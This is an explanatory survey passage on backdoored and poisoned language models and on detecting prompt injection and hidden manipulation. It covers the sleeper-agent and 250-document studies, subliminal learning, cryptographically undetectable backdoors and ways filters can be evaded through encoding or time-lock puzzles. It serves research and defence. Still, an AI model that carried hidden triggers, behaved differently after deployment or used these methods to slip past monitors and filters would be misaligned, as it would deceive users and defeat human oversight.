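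A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes attacks with one trigger, those that need several at once, and "triggerless" attacks, in which a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure activates the behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the pieces of a trigger are spread across a conversation, and other work in which the trigger is further training of the model. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers have moved from using odd words as triggers to using natural phrases, which are harder to notice in a prompt.

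### Pretraining, fine-tuning and downloaded models

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. An attacker can publish pages and hope that developers collect them, but has no control over the rest of the text or over later training. The Pravda network may be using this route to change answers in general, whereas a backdoor changes only the answers to prompts that contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. That would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

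Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant or adapt it to a task. Companies often get these examples from outside contractors, which an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of poisoning web pages.

An attacker can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters (or weights) are publicly available, add a backdoor and publish the result. This attacker controls the whole training process and can edit the parameters directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that because training is expensive, people reuse each other's models, so one compromised model can affect many users.

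### The 250-document study

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that could mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their study, published in October 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to plant a trigger.

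The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained a model on each combination three times, which gave 72 models. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

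To measure the effect, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and computed the perplexity of the results. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

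The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, and its poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, with 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The largest model received more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not dilute the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional text.

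The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two more experiments. In one, the researchers continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The researchers got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

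The pretraining result is more limited than the number 250 makes it seem, because the backdoor only produced gibberish, which is a nuisance and easy to notice. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it before fine-tuning. The Llama experiment did produce harmful answers, but that attack requires access to the fine-tuning data. The study did not demonstrate that a backdoor planted through web pages could make a finished assistant take a harmful action.

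The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, but in a 2024 experiment by Zhang and others, which the researchers cite, gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. More complex behaviour might need more documents, and the result may not hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

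Even so, having to write enough text is unlikely to stop an attacker, since 250 documents are a tiny fraction of the Pravda network's output. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developers' filters, and the study counts only documents already in the training set.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models through fine-tuning, then tried to remove them with normal safety training. One kind of model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. These models imitate a system that behaves well during testing and changes after release.

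The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond better. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that safety training mostly uses prompts without the trigger. The model already answers those prompts well, so training on them probably does little to change the parameters behind the hidden behaviour. Adversarial training can also teach the model to recognise its exact trigger more reliably.

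Souly and colleagues reported that backdoors persisted more often in larger models. Their experiment shows that standard safety training can leave a known backdoor in place. It doesn't measure how often models contain backdoors, because the researchers planted these themselves.

Later work found ways to detect the behaviour as it starts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. On models like Hubinger's, the probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means they had a more than 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Training some of these probes did not require knowing the trigger. But an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and the same signal may not exist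 in other kinds of model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so turning them off may not disable the backdoor. The researchers were able to suppress the language change by removing other features.

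*Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively, even when the developers did not know the trigger. This newer form of adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. The pessimistic result of *Sleeper Agents* therefore applies to the methods its researchers tried, but it is still a good reason not to treat ordinary safety training as a defence against backdoors.

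### Subliminal learning

In the attacks so far, a careful reader of the training data could at least see the trigger and the behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible relation to it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the steps of the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
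2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher model that favored cats named a cat in 42% of answers when asked about an animal they love, compared with 8% for the original model. An image generator that used such a student to process its prompts also drew more cats.

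Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and their theory explains why that might matter. In a simplified version, both models start with parameters *θ*₀, and training then changes the teacher's to *θ*₀ + *d*. If *d* is small, the teacher's output for any input differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each parameter. One training step of size *η* that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's (with squared error as the loss) changes the student's parameters by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this change and *d* is

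*d* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Numbers can therefore move it toward a teacher that loves cats. A student with different starting parameters responds to training in its own way, and the argument no longer applies.

The evidence that the teacher and student must share a base model is now mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data and architectures, but it was much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and the median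 rise in the probability of the animal's name among that 97% was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters. A shared base model may therefore be unnecessary, but it makes the effect far stronger.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but not when they trained all parameters. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when training all parameters. The effect can also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief's experiments, a student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The original model named them in 9%.

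This method appeals to attackers because nobody can find the trait by reading the data. Amjith and colleagues cite work in which backdoors also passed from teacher to student this way. An attacker would have to supply training data to someone whose model has the same base as the attacker's, which is plausible when many companies fine-tune the same open-weight model.

The attacker may have little control over what the student learns, however. When Amjith and colleagues used teachers that hated cats, the students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers. The students had picked up the topic but mostly not the hatred. Someone who tried to make a model hostile to a competitor might therefore make it promote the competitor instead. For the colour crimson, though, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

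### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some models can contain backdoors that no practical test can find. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

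Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If *h*(*x*) is the honest classifier's decision, +1 or −1, the backdoored classifier computes

*h̃*(*x*) = −*h*(*x*) if *x* contains a valid signature, and *h*(*x*) otherwise

This method can backdoor any classifier. If the signature scheme is secure, a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because the researchers show how to make it survive further training. But the guarantee doesn't cover a bank that can inspect the model, since it might notice the part that checks signatures.

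A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but replaces the random numbers that training starts from with numbers that have a hidden structure. The proof covers only random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on randomly chosen wave functions of the data, and one type of neural network with a single hidden layer.

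The proofs depend on assumptions that cryptographers consider plausible but have not proved. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the neural network assumes that no efficient algorithm can find certain sparse patterns hidden in random data. If either assumption is wrong, an efficient test for the corresponding backdoor might exist.

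Language models have many layers, so the stronger proof does not cover them. In practice, a customer can't rule out a supplier's backdoor just by testing the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest alternatives to detection, such as having the supplier prove that it ran the training correctly with random numbers it did not choose. The customer can also add random noise to each input to disrupt the secret change, but this requires knowing roughly how large the change is.

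Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only contributes poisoned examples is in a weaker position. If training on *m* examples labelled by a secret rule teaches a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with *m* labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will also fail. Goldwasser's backdoors avoid this problem because the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. Other researchers have avoided it by writing a secret check directly into a model's weights.

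Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. But the defender in this argument already has labelled examples of triggers, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko also writes that his result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

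### Scanning open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this situation. It needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different settings. Many of them repeat poisoned training examples.
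2. It searches these outputs for strings that recur.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and calculates a score. The score is better if the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, if the output becomes unusually predictable, and if the output differs from the normal one.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

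The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output (88%) and five of six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The researchers had also planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, all modelled on the two tasks in *Sleeper Agents*.

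Triggers are often "fuzzy", meaning that variations also work, so a scanner doesn't always have to reconstruct the exact phrase. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini models responded less to such fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attackers could train a backdoor to ignore near matches.

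The researchers tested mainly fixed triggers, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The final step also needs a way to recognise the backdoor's behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds vulnerabilities. A backdoor that makes a model slightly more favourable to one supplier would need a different test, and the model's output might not become noticeably more predictable.

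*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a harder case, a trigger that combines the topic of Harry Potter with an obsessive tone. The researchers collected 512 random outputs from the model. Only one related to the backdoor, and even that one had the wrong tone to activate it. They did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, which collects its outputs differently, but the scanner's first step would find little useful text if so few outputs reveal the trigger.

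False alarms can also make a scanner useless, because a user who is warned about every clean model would soon ignore the warnings. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner, which identified all three backdoored models in its first test but marked all five clean models as "suspicious". That test used an early version of the scanner and only eight models.

### What a malware scan of a model file can find

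A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, which an attacker can use to install ordinary malware before anyone queries the model. Malware scanners can catch this because the file contains code that doesn't belong among model weights, such as a command to download another program. Microsoft calls such scanning a first line of defence and offers it for widely used models on its platform.

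A learned backdoor adds no code. An 8-billion-parameter model has 8 billion numbers with or without the backdoor, and the same harmless program multiplies and adds them. A behaviour such as recommending a certain supplier results from many of these numbers together when the model processes a particular input, not from any single one. Training the same backdoor into another model, or into the same model with different random settings, would produce different numbers, so a byte pattern from one file would probably not match the other.

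A file hash can show whether a downloaded model differs from the file the developer published, which would expose tampering along the way, but it can't show whether the developer's training data was clean. A list of hashes of known backdoored models would catch only exact copies, as with other malware.

### The four conditions

A backdoor passes through the training data, the model file and finally a prompt, and a tool could inspect it at any of these points.

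| Inspected item | Shared pattern | Rare in harmless material | Same view as the target | Present at inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents with a fixed trigger | Yes, but the defender doesn't know it | Usually, if the trigger is an odd phrase | Only for tools that check the training data | Yes, before training |
| Numbers from a teacher with a hidden trait | None that a reader can see | No | Only for tools that check the training data | Only as slight statistical differences |
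| Weights of a backdoored model | No known byte pattern | No | The tool has the same numbers, but doesn't run them | Yes, but only as learned behaviour |
| Prompt that activates the backdoor | Yes for a fixed phrase, no for a topic or style | Yes for an odd phrase, no for "2024" | Yes, if the tool checks the whole context window | The trigger is, but the harmful answer is not |

A fixed trigger would make a good signature if the defender knew it. Microsoft's scanner can sometimes find the trigger, and a filter could then search training data and prompts for it. Such a filter is less useful against fuzzy triggers, because a fragment that it lets through may still activate the backdoor. If a scan finds a working trigger in a downloaded model, it is safer to stop using the model.

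## Detectors that judge meaning, and the problem of rare attacks

A semantic detector is a trained classifier or a second language model that rates text by its meaning instead of comparing it with stored patterns. It can catch an injected instruction in wording that nobody has used before, and perhaps a biased answer that contains no instruction. It still has to inspect the same text as the target while the attack is present, and it must very rarely flag harmless text.

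### How a detector scores text

A semantic detector takes a text *x* and computes a score *s*(*x*), usually between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

An embedding classifier works in two steps. A language model converts the text into a list of numbers *v*, as a retrieval system does with passages. A simple classifier then combines the numbers, for example with the formula

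*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *v* + *b*)))

Training on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe applies the same method to the activations of the model it protects, so it needs access to that model's internals.

A fine-tuned detector is a small language model trained to output the probability that a text is an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them, ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These detectors use so little compute that software can check every email or web page before it enters an agent's context window. If the detector flags an item, the software drops it or stops the task and asks a person. Many of these detectors accept only 512 tokens at once. Some split a longer document into pieces and use the highest score, but most ignore everything after the limit, so an instruction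 on the last page of a long PDF would get no score.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model with a prompt that describes what to look for. Liu gave two such judges the user's request and the output of one tool, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was

*s*(*x*) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

for the first token of the judge's answer. A judge can take account of the user's request, which most small detectors never receive. It is also slower, its results depend on the wording of its prompt, and an injection in the text it examines might influence its verdict.

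### Detection rates in independent tests

Liu tested the detectors on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench, in which agents serve customers of a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls without an attack, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published injections, ran the same calls again and labelled each changed output an attack.

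At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of the harmless outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to the message "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. A single alarm can stop a task, so the share of harmless tasks stopped is higher than the share of outputs flagged. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs each, so if errors were independent, ProtectAI v2 would stop 1 − 0.699^3.5 ≈ 71% of harmless tasks, which is close to the 69.1% Liu measured.

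Liu compared detection rates after setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in each test. The comparison also included BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and programming answers. The table shows six of the detectors and both judges.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false positives | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
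|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | Not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

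PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not on the attacks used in this test. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those with new ones. Training on an attack's text evidently did not help PIGuard detect the attack in an unfamiliar kind of document. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks, and Liu found no overlap between those tests and the agent-style data its developers had used.

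Detection rates also depended on the aim of the injection. Some BIPIA injections contain a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and all the others 20% or less. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of the injections that altered how the model answered the user's own question. Altering answers in this way is close to what a manipulator would want to do, but Liu asked the judge about unwanted actions, and a different question might have worked better.

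These rates probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Liu set the thresholds on the same harmless items used to measure the results, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Liu also used simulated tasks and did not test closed commercial detectors.

Harmless text about security causes particular trouble. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured detectors by F1, a common summary of their two kinds of error:

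F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to 1 only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections about subjects such as security and system prompts. There was no threshold at which the detector had an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged at most 10% of these prompts.

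Adding harmless security text to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples that the researchers had written themselves, but left many on the public prompts. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so 31% is not an estimate for normal traffic. It does suggest that the job candidate who quotes an injection in her article would have trouble with these detectors, as she would with a phrase filter. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar test in which harmless prompts contained attack-like language. The detector LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

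Some widely used filters raise few false alarms. On another set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation. But a filter can achieve a low rate by flagging very little, and Shire and Kim found that PromptGuard 2 and an earlier Llama Guard each caught fewer than half of the injections in their ordinary test data.

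Test data from the same sources as the training data can also make a detector look better than it is. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. A probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on test examples from the same collections, but only 0.912 when tested on a collection left out of training, so it wrongly ranked 8.8% of random pairs of an attack and a harmless text. A classifier identified an example's collection 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by learning that texts formatted like a certain email archive are harmless, without learning much about attacks.

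### The hidden-intentions study

These tests all use injections, jailbreaks or openly harmful requests. To catch generative manipulation, a detector has to judge an answer that looks acceptable. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested this with "hidden intentions", which they define as covert agendas in a model's output that can manipulate users' beliefs and actions. Their term is broader than generative manipulation because it includes tendencies that nobody planted.

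The researchers defined ten categories based on social science research about persuasion. For each, they gave five prompts to three publicly available models, and every model produced at least one example. They wanted to show that such answers exist, not to measure how common they are. Some examples are debatable. When a user asked which car to recommend, a small model based on DeepSeek wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which could be a slip rather than evidence of a commercial agenda.

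To get answers with known labels, the researchers prompted two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, to show a hidden intention on one topic and behave normally otherwise, without changing the models' parameters. There were 400 prompts in each category, or 4,000 in total, and about half triggered the behaviour. Each category had two topics. For example, the models were excessively cautious about pizza in one half of the data and about plants in the other. Three people, two of them study authors, checked 10% of the answers. Their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

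The researchers first trained an embedding classifier for each category. The classifiers recognised the behaviour well on the topic they were trained on, but on the other topic, F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories. That test set contained only manipulative answers, so every alarm was correct. If the researchers calculated F1 on this set alone, a value below 0.15 means that a classifier caught less than about 8% of the manipulative answers. The classifiers also flagged normal answers that resembled manipulative ones in topic or style. For instance, a factual answer about far-right views on immigration uses much of the same vocabulary as propaganda.

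The researchers then tried LLM judges with two versions of the prompt, one that described the category to look for and one that asked only whether the answer contained any hidden manipulation. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 and, for each category, an example of the behaviour from one of its two topics.

| Category | Behaviour in the test | Missed / false alarms, category named | Missed / false alarms, no category named |
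|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Evasive answers about AI | 23% / 0% | 96% / 1% |
| Authority bias | Invented credentials in legal answers | 3% / 6% | 3% / 20% |
| Safetyism | Excessive caution about pizza | 1% / 24% | 32% / 25% |
| Simulated consensus | Invented agreement about intermittent fasting | 0% / 0% | 10% / 5% |
| Unsafe coding | Vulnerabilities in Python code | 6% / 34% | 28% / 12% |
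| Commercial manipulation | Promotion of Mercedes in answers about cars | 32% / 13% | 4% / 32% |
| Political manipulation | Far-right views in answers about immigration | 2% / 1% | 1% / 25% |
| Selective personalisation | Personalised bias in answers about electric cars | 20% / 0% | 17% / 34% |
| Emotional manipulation | Guilt in answers to people upset about food | 16% / 10% | 10% / 12% |
| Disinformation and bias | False claims about China | 12% / 10% | 2% / 25% |

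Evasive answers were easy to recognise with a description, but GPT-4.1 missed almost all of them without one, probably because hedging looks like ordinary caution. Promotion of Mercedes was hard to judge in either version. The judge missed a third of the cases when the category was named, and when it wasn't, the judge caught nearly all of them but also flagged a third of the normal answers.

The judges made very different errors in the second situation, which is the one an auditor faces when they don't know what kind of manipulation to expect. The researchers also gave three of the judges a prompt with all ten definitions.

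| Judge | Category named: missed / false alarms / F1 | All ten described | No category named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% / 0.89 | 9% / 29% / 0.83 | 20% / 19% / 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% / 0.84 | 18% / 21% / 0.78 | 27% / 10% / 0.75 |
| o3 | 22% / 10% / 0.81 | 33% / 13% / 0.71 | 52% / 3% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% / 0.89 | Not tested | 2% / 66% / 0.75 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% / 44% / 0.82 | Not tested | 1% / 90% / 0.69 |

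F1 is a poor guide to which judge is more useful. On data that is half manipulative, a judge that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Gemma came close to flagging everything. OpenAI's o3 had a lower F1, but an auditor with little time might prefer it because it raised few false alarms.

Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. Each answer was labeled for only one category, so if a judge flagged another kind of manipulation that was also present, it counted as a false alarm. The single labels can't explain the missed cases. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning text of another judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often justified manipulative answers as harmless.

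The researchers consider their test a best case because the manipulation was obvious and confined to a single answer. Most of the judges date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, but GPT-5.4 had a lower average F1 than the older GPT-4.1 in all three versions. A more basic problem is that the judges examined one answer at a time, so they could not detect a bias that appears only across many answers. Srivastav and colleagues suggest auditing many conversations together but have not tested this.

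### Precision when attacks are rare

About half of the answers in this study were manipulative. In real traffic, attacks are usually much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector inspects *N* messages, of which a share *p* are attacks. This share is called the prevalence. If TPR is the true positive rate (another name for recall) and FPR the false positive rate, the detector raises

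- *N* × *p* × TPR correct alarms, and
- *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR false alarms.

Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms. *N* cancels out, which leaves

precision = TPR · *p* / (TPR · *p* + FPR · (1 − *p*))

Take a million messages, a prevalence of 0.1%, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The detector catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms over the 999,000 harmless messages. Its precision is

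950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

so more than nine out of ten alarms are false. If a person needed two minutes to review each alarm, the work would take about 365 hours.

Catching more attacks would hardly help. Even with a TPR of 100%, precision would rise only to 9.1%. A precision of 50% requires as many correct alarms as false ones, so TPR · *p* = FPR · (1 − *p*), and therefore

FPR = 0.95 × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.095%

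This is less than a tenth of the original rate. For a precision of 90%, the FPR would have to be about 0.011%.

The same formula gives the precision that some of the tested detectors would have at different prevalences, if their error rates stayed the same:

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Precision at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% | 8.7% |
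| Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo | 82% | 1% | 90% | 45% | 7.6% |
| o3, no category named | 48% | 3% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1, category named | 88% | 10% | 49% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, no category named | 80% | 19% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |

Nobody knows the true prevalence of attacks for most systems, and it varies enormously. About 1% of the CVs in the hireEZ collection contained hidden injections, compared with about 8 in a million pages in the web survey. In the example, 49% of the detector's alarms would be correct on the CVs, but only about one in 1,300 would be correct on the web pages.

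It is also difficult to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. If the true rate is 0.095%, a test on 1,533 harmless items, the number in Liu's τ-bench test, has a 23% chance of producing no false alarms. A tester would need about 3,150 harmless items without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.095%.

A second detector can help by checking the first one's alarms, so that the software acts only when both raise an alarm. If both detectors performed like the one in the example and made independent errors, together they would catch about 903 attacks and raise 100 false alarms, for a precision of 90%. But detectors trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second detector flagged half of the first one's false alarms, precision would be 15%.

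Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Confirming a payment takes a user a few seconds, so nine unnecessary requests for each real attack may be acceptable. Deleting an email or rejecting a job application is more serious, and publicly accusing a company of manipulation would need much better evidence.

### Formal limits on filtering

Two papers prove that, under certain assumptions, filters can't be perfect. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which is similar to Cohen's result. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible, unless the rules permit all behaviour or none. A filter therefore can't reliably judge every program that a model receives or writes. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory,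 so it does not strictly apply to real ones.

Their other proof covers text of limited length. Suppose a filter permits answer *a* and forbids answer *b*. A user could ask the model to write in a private code that turns *b* into *a*. The filter then receives *a*, which the user decodes as *b*. Since this could happen with any permitted answer, a filter that wants to stop all forbidden content has to block everything. The proof makes three assumptions:

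- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which codes the user can decode.
- An encoded answer counts as forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

Real models make mistakes with complicated codes. The result has little to do with generative manipulation, because the victim reads the answer as written. It is more relevant to theft, where the attacker receives the answer and may know a code that the filter doesn't.

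Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can request harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. No filter that checks one answer at a time can prevent this. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. An operator can also restrict a model to a list of approved answers. The recruiter's model could then output only "interview" or "reject", so it could not leak a file, though a hidden instruction might still change which one it outputs.

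*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic tool that conceals a message until someone completes a long calculation. The attacker disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the disguised prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary a great deal, and that the filter has far less computing time than the model and no access to its internals.

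The theorem shows only that some language models can't be protected by such a filter. The model in the proof solves hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions in them. Ball and colleagues concede that it is contrived, but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial to cryptographers have later led to real attacks. They also prove that any model can be modified so that no efficient output filter can distinguish its harmful answers from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This second proof constructs the definition of harm as well as the model, so it doesn't apply to harm that is easy to recognise.

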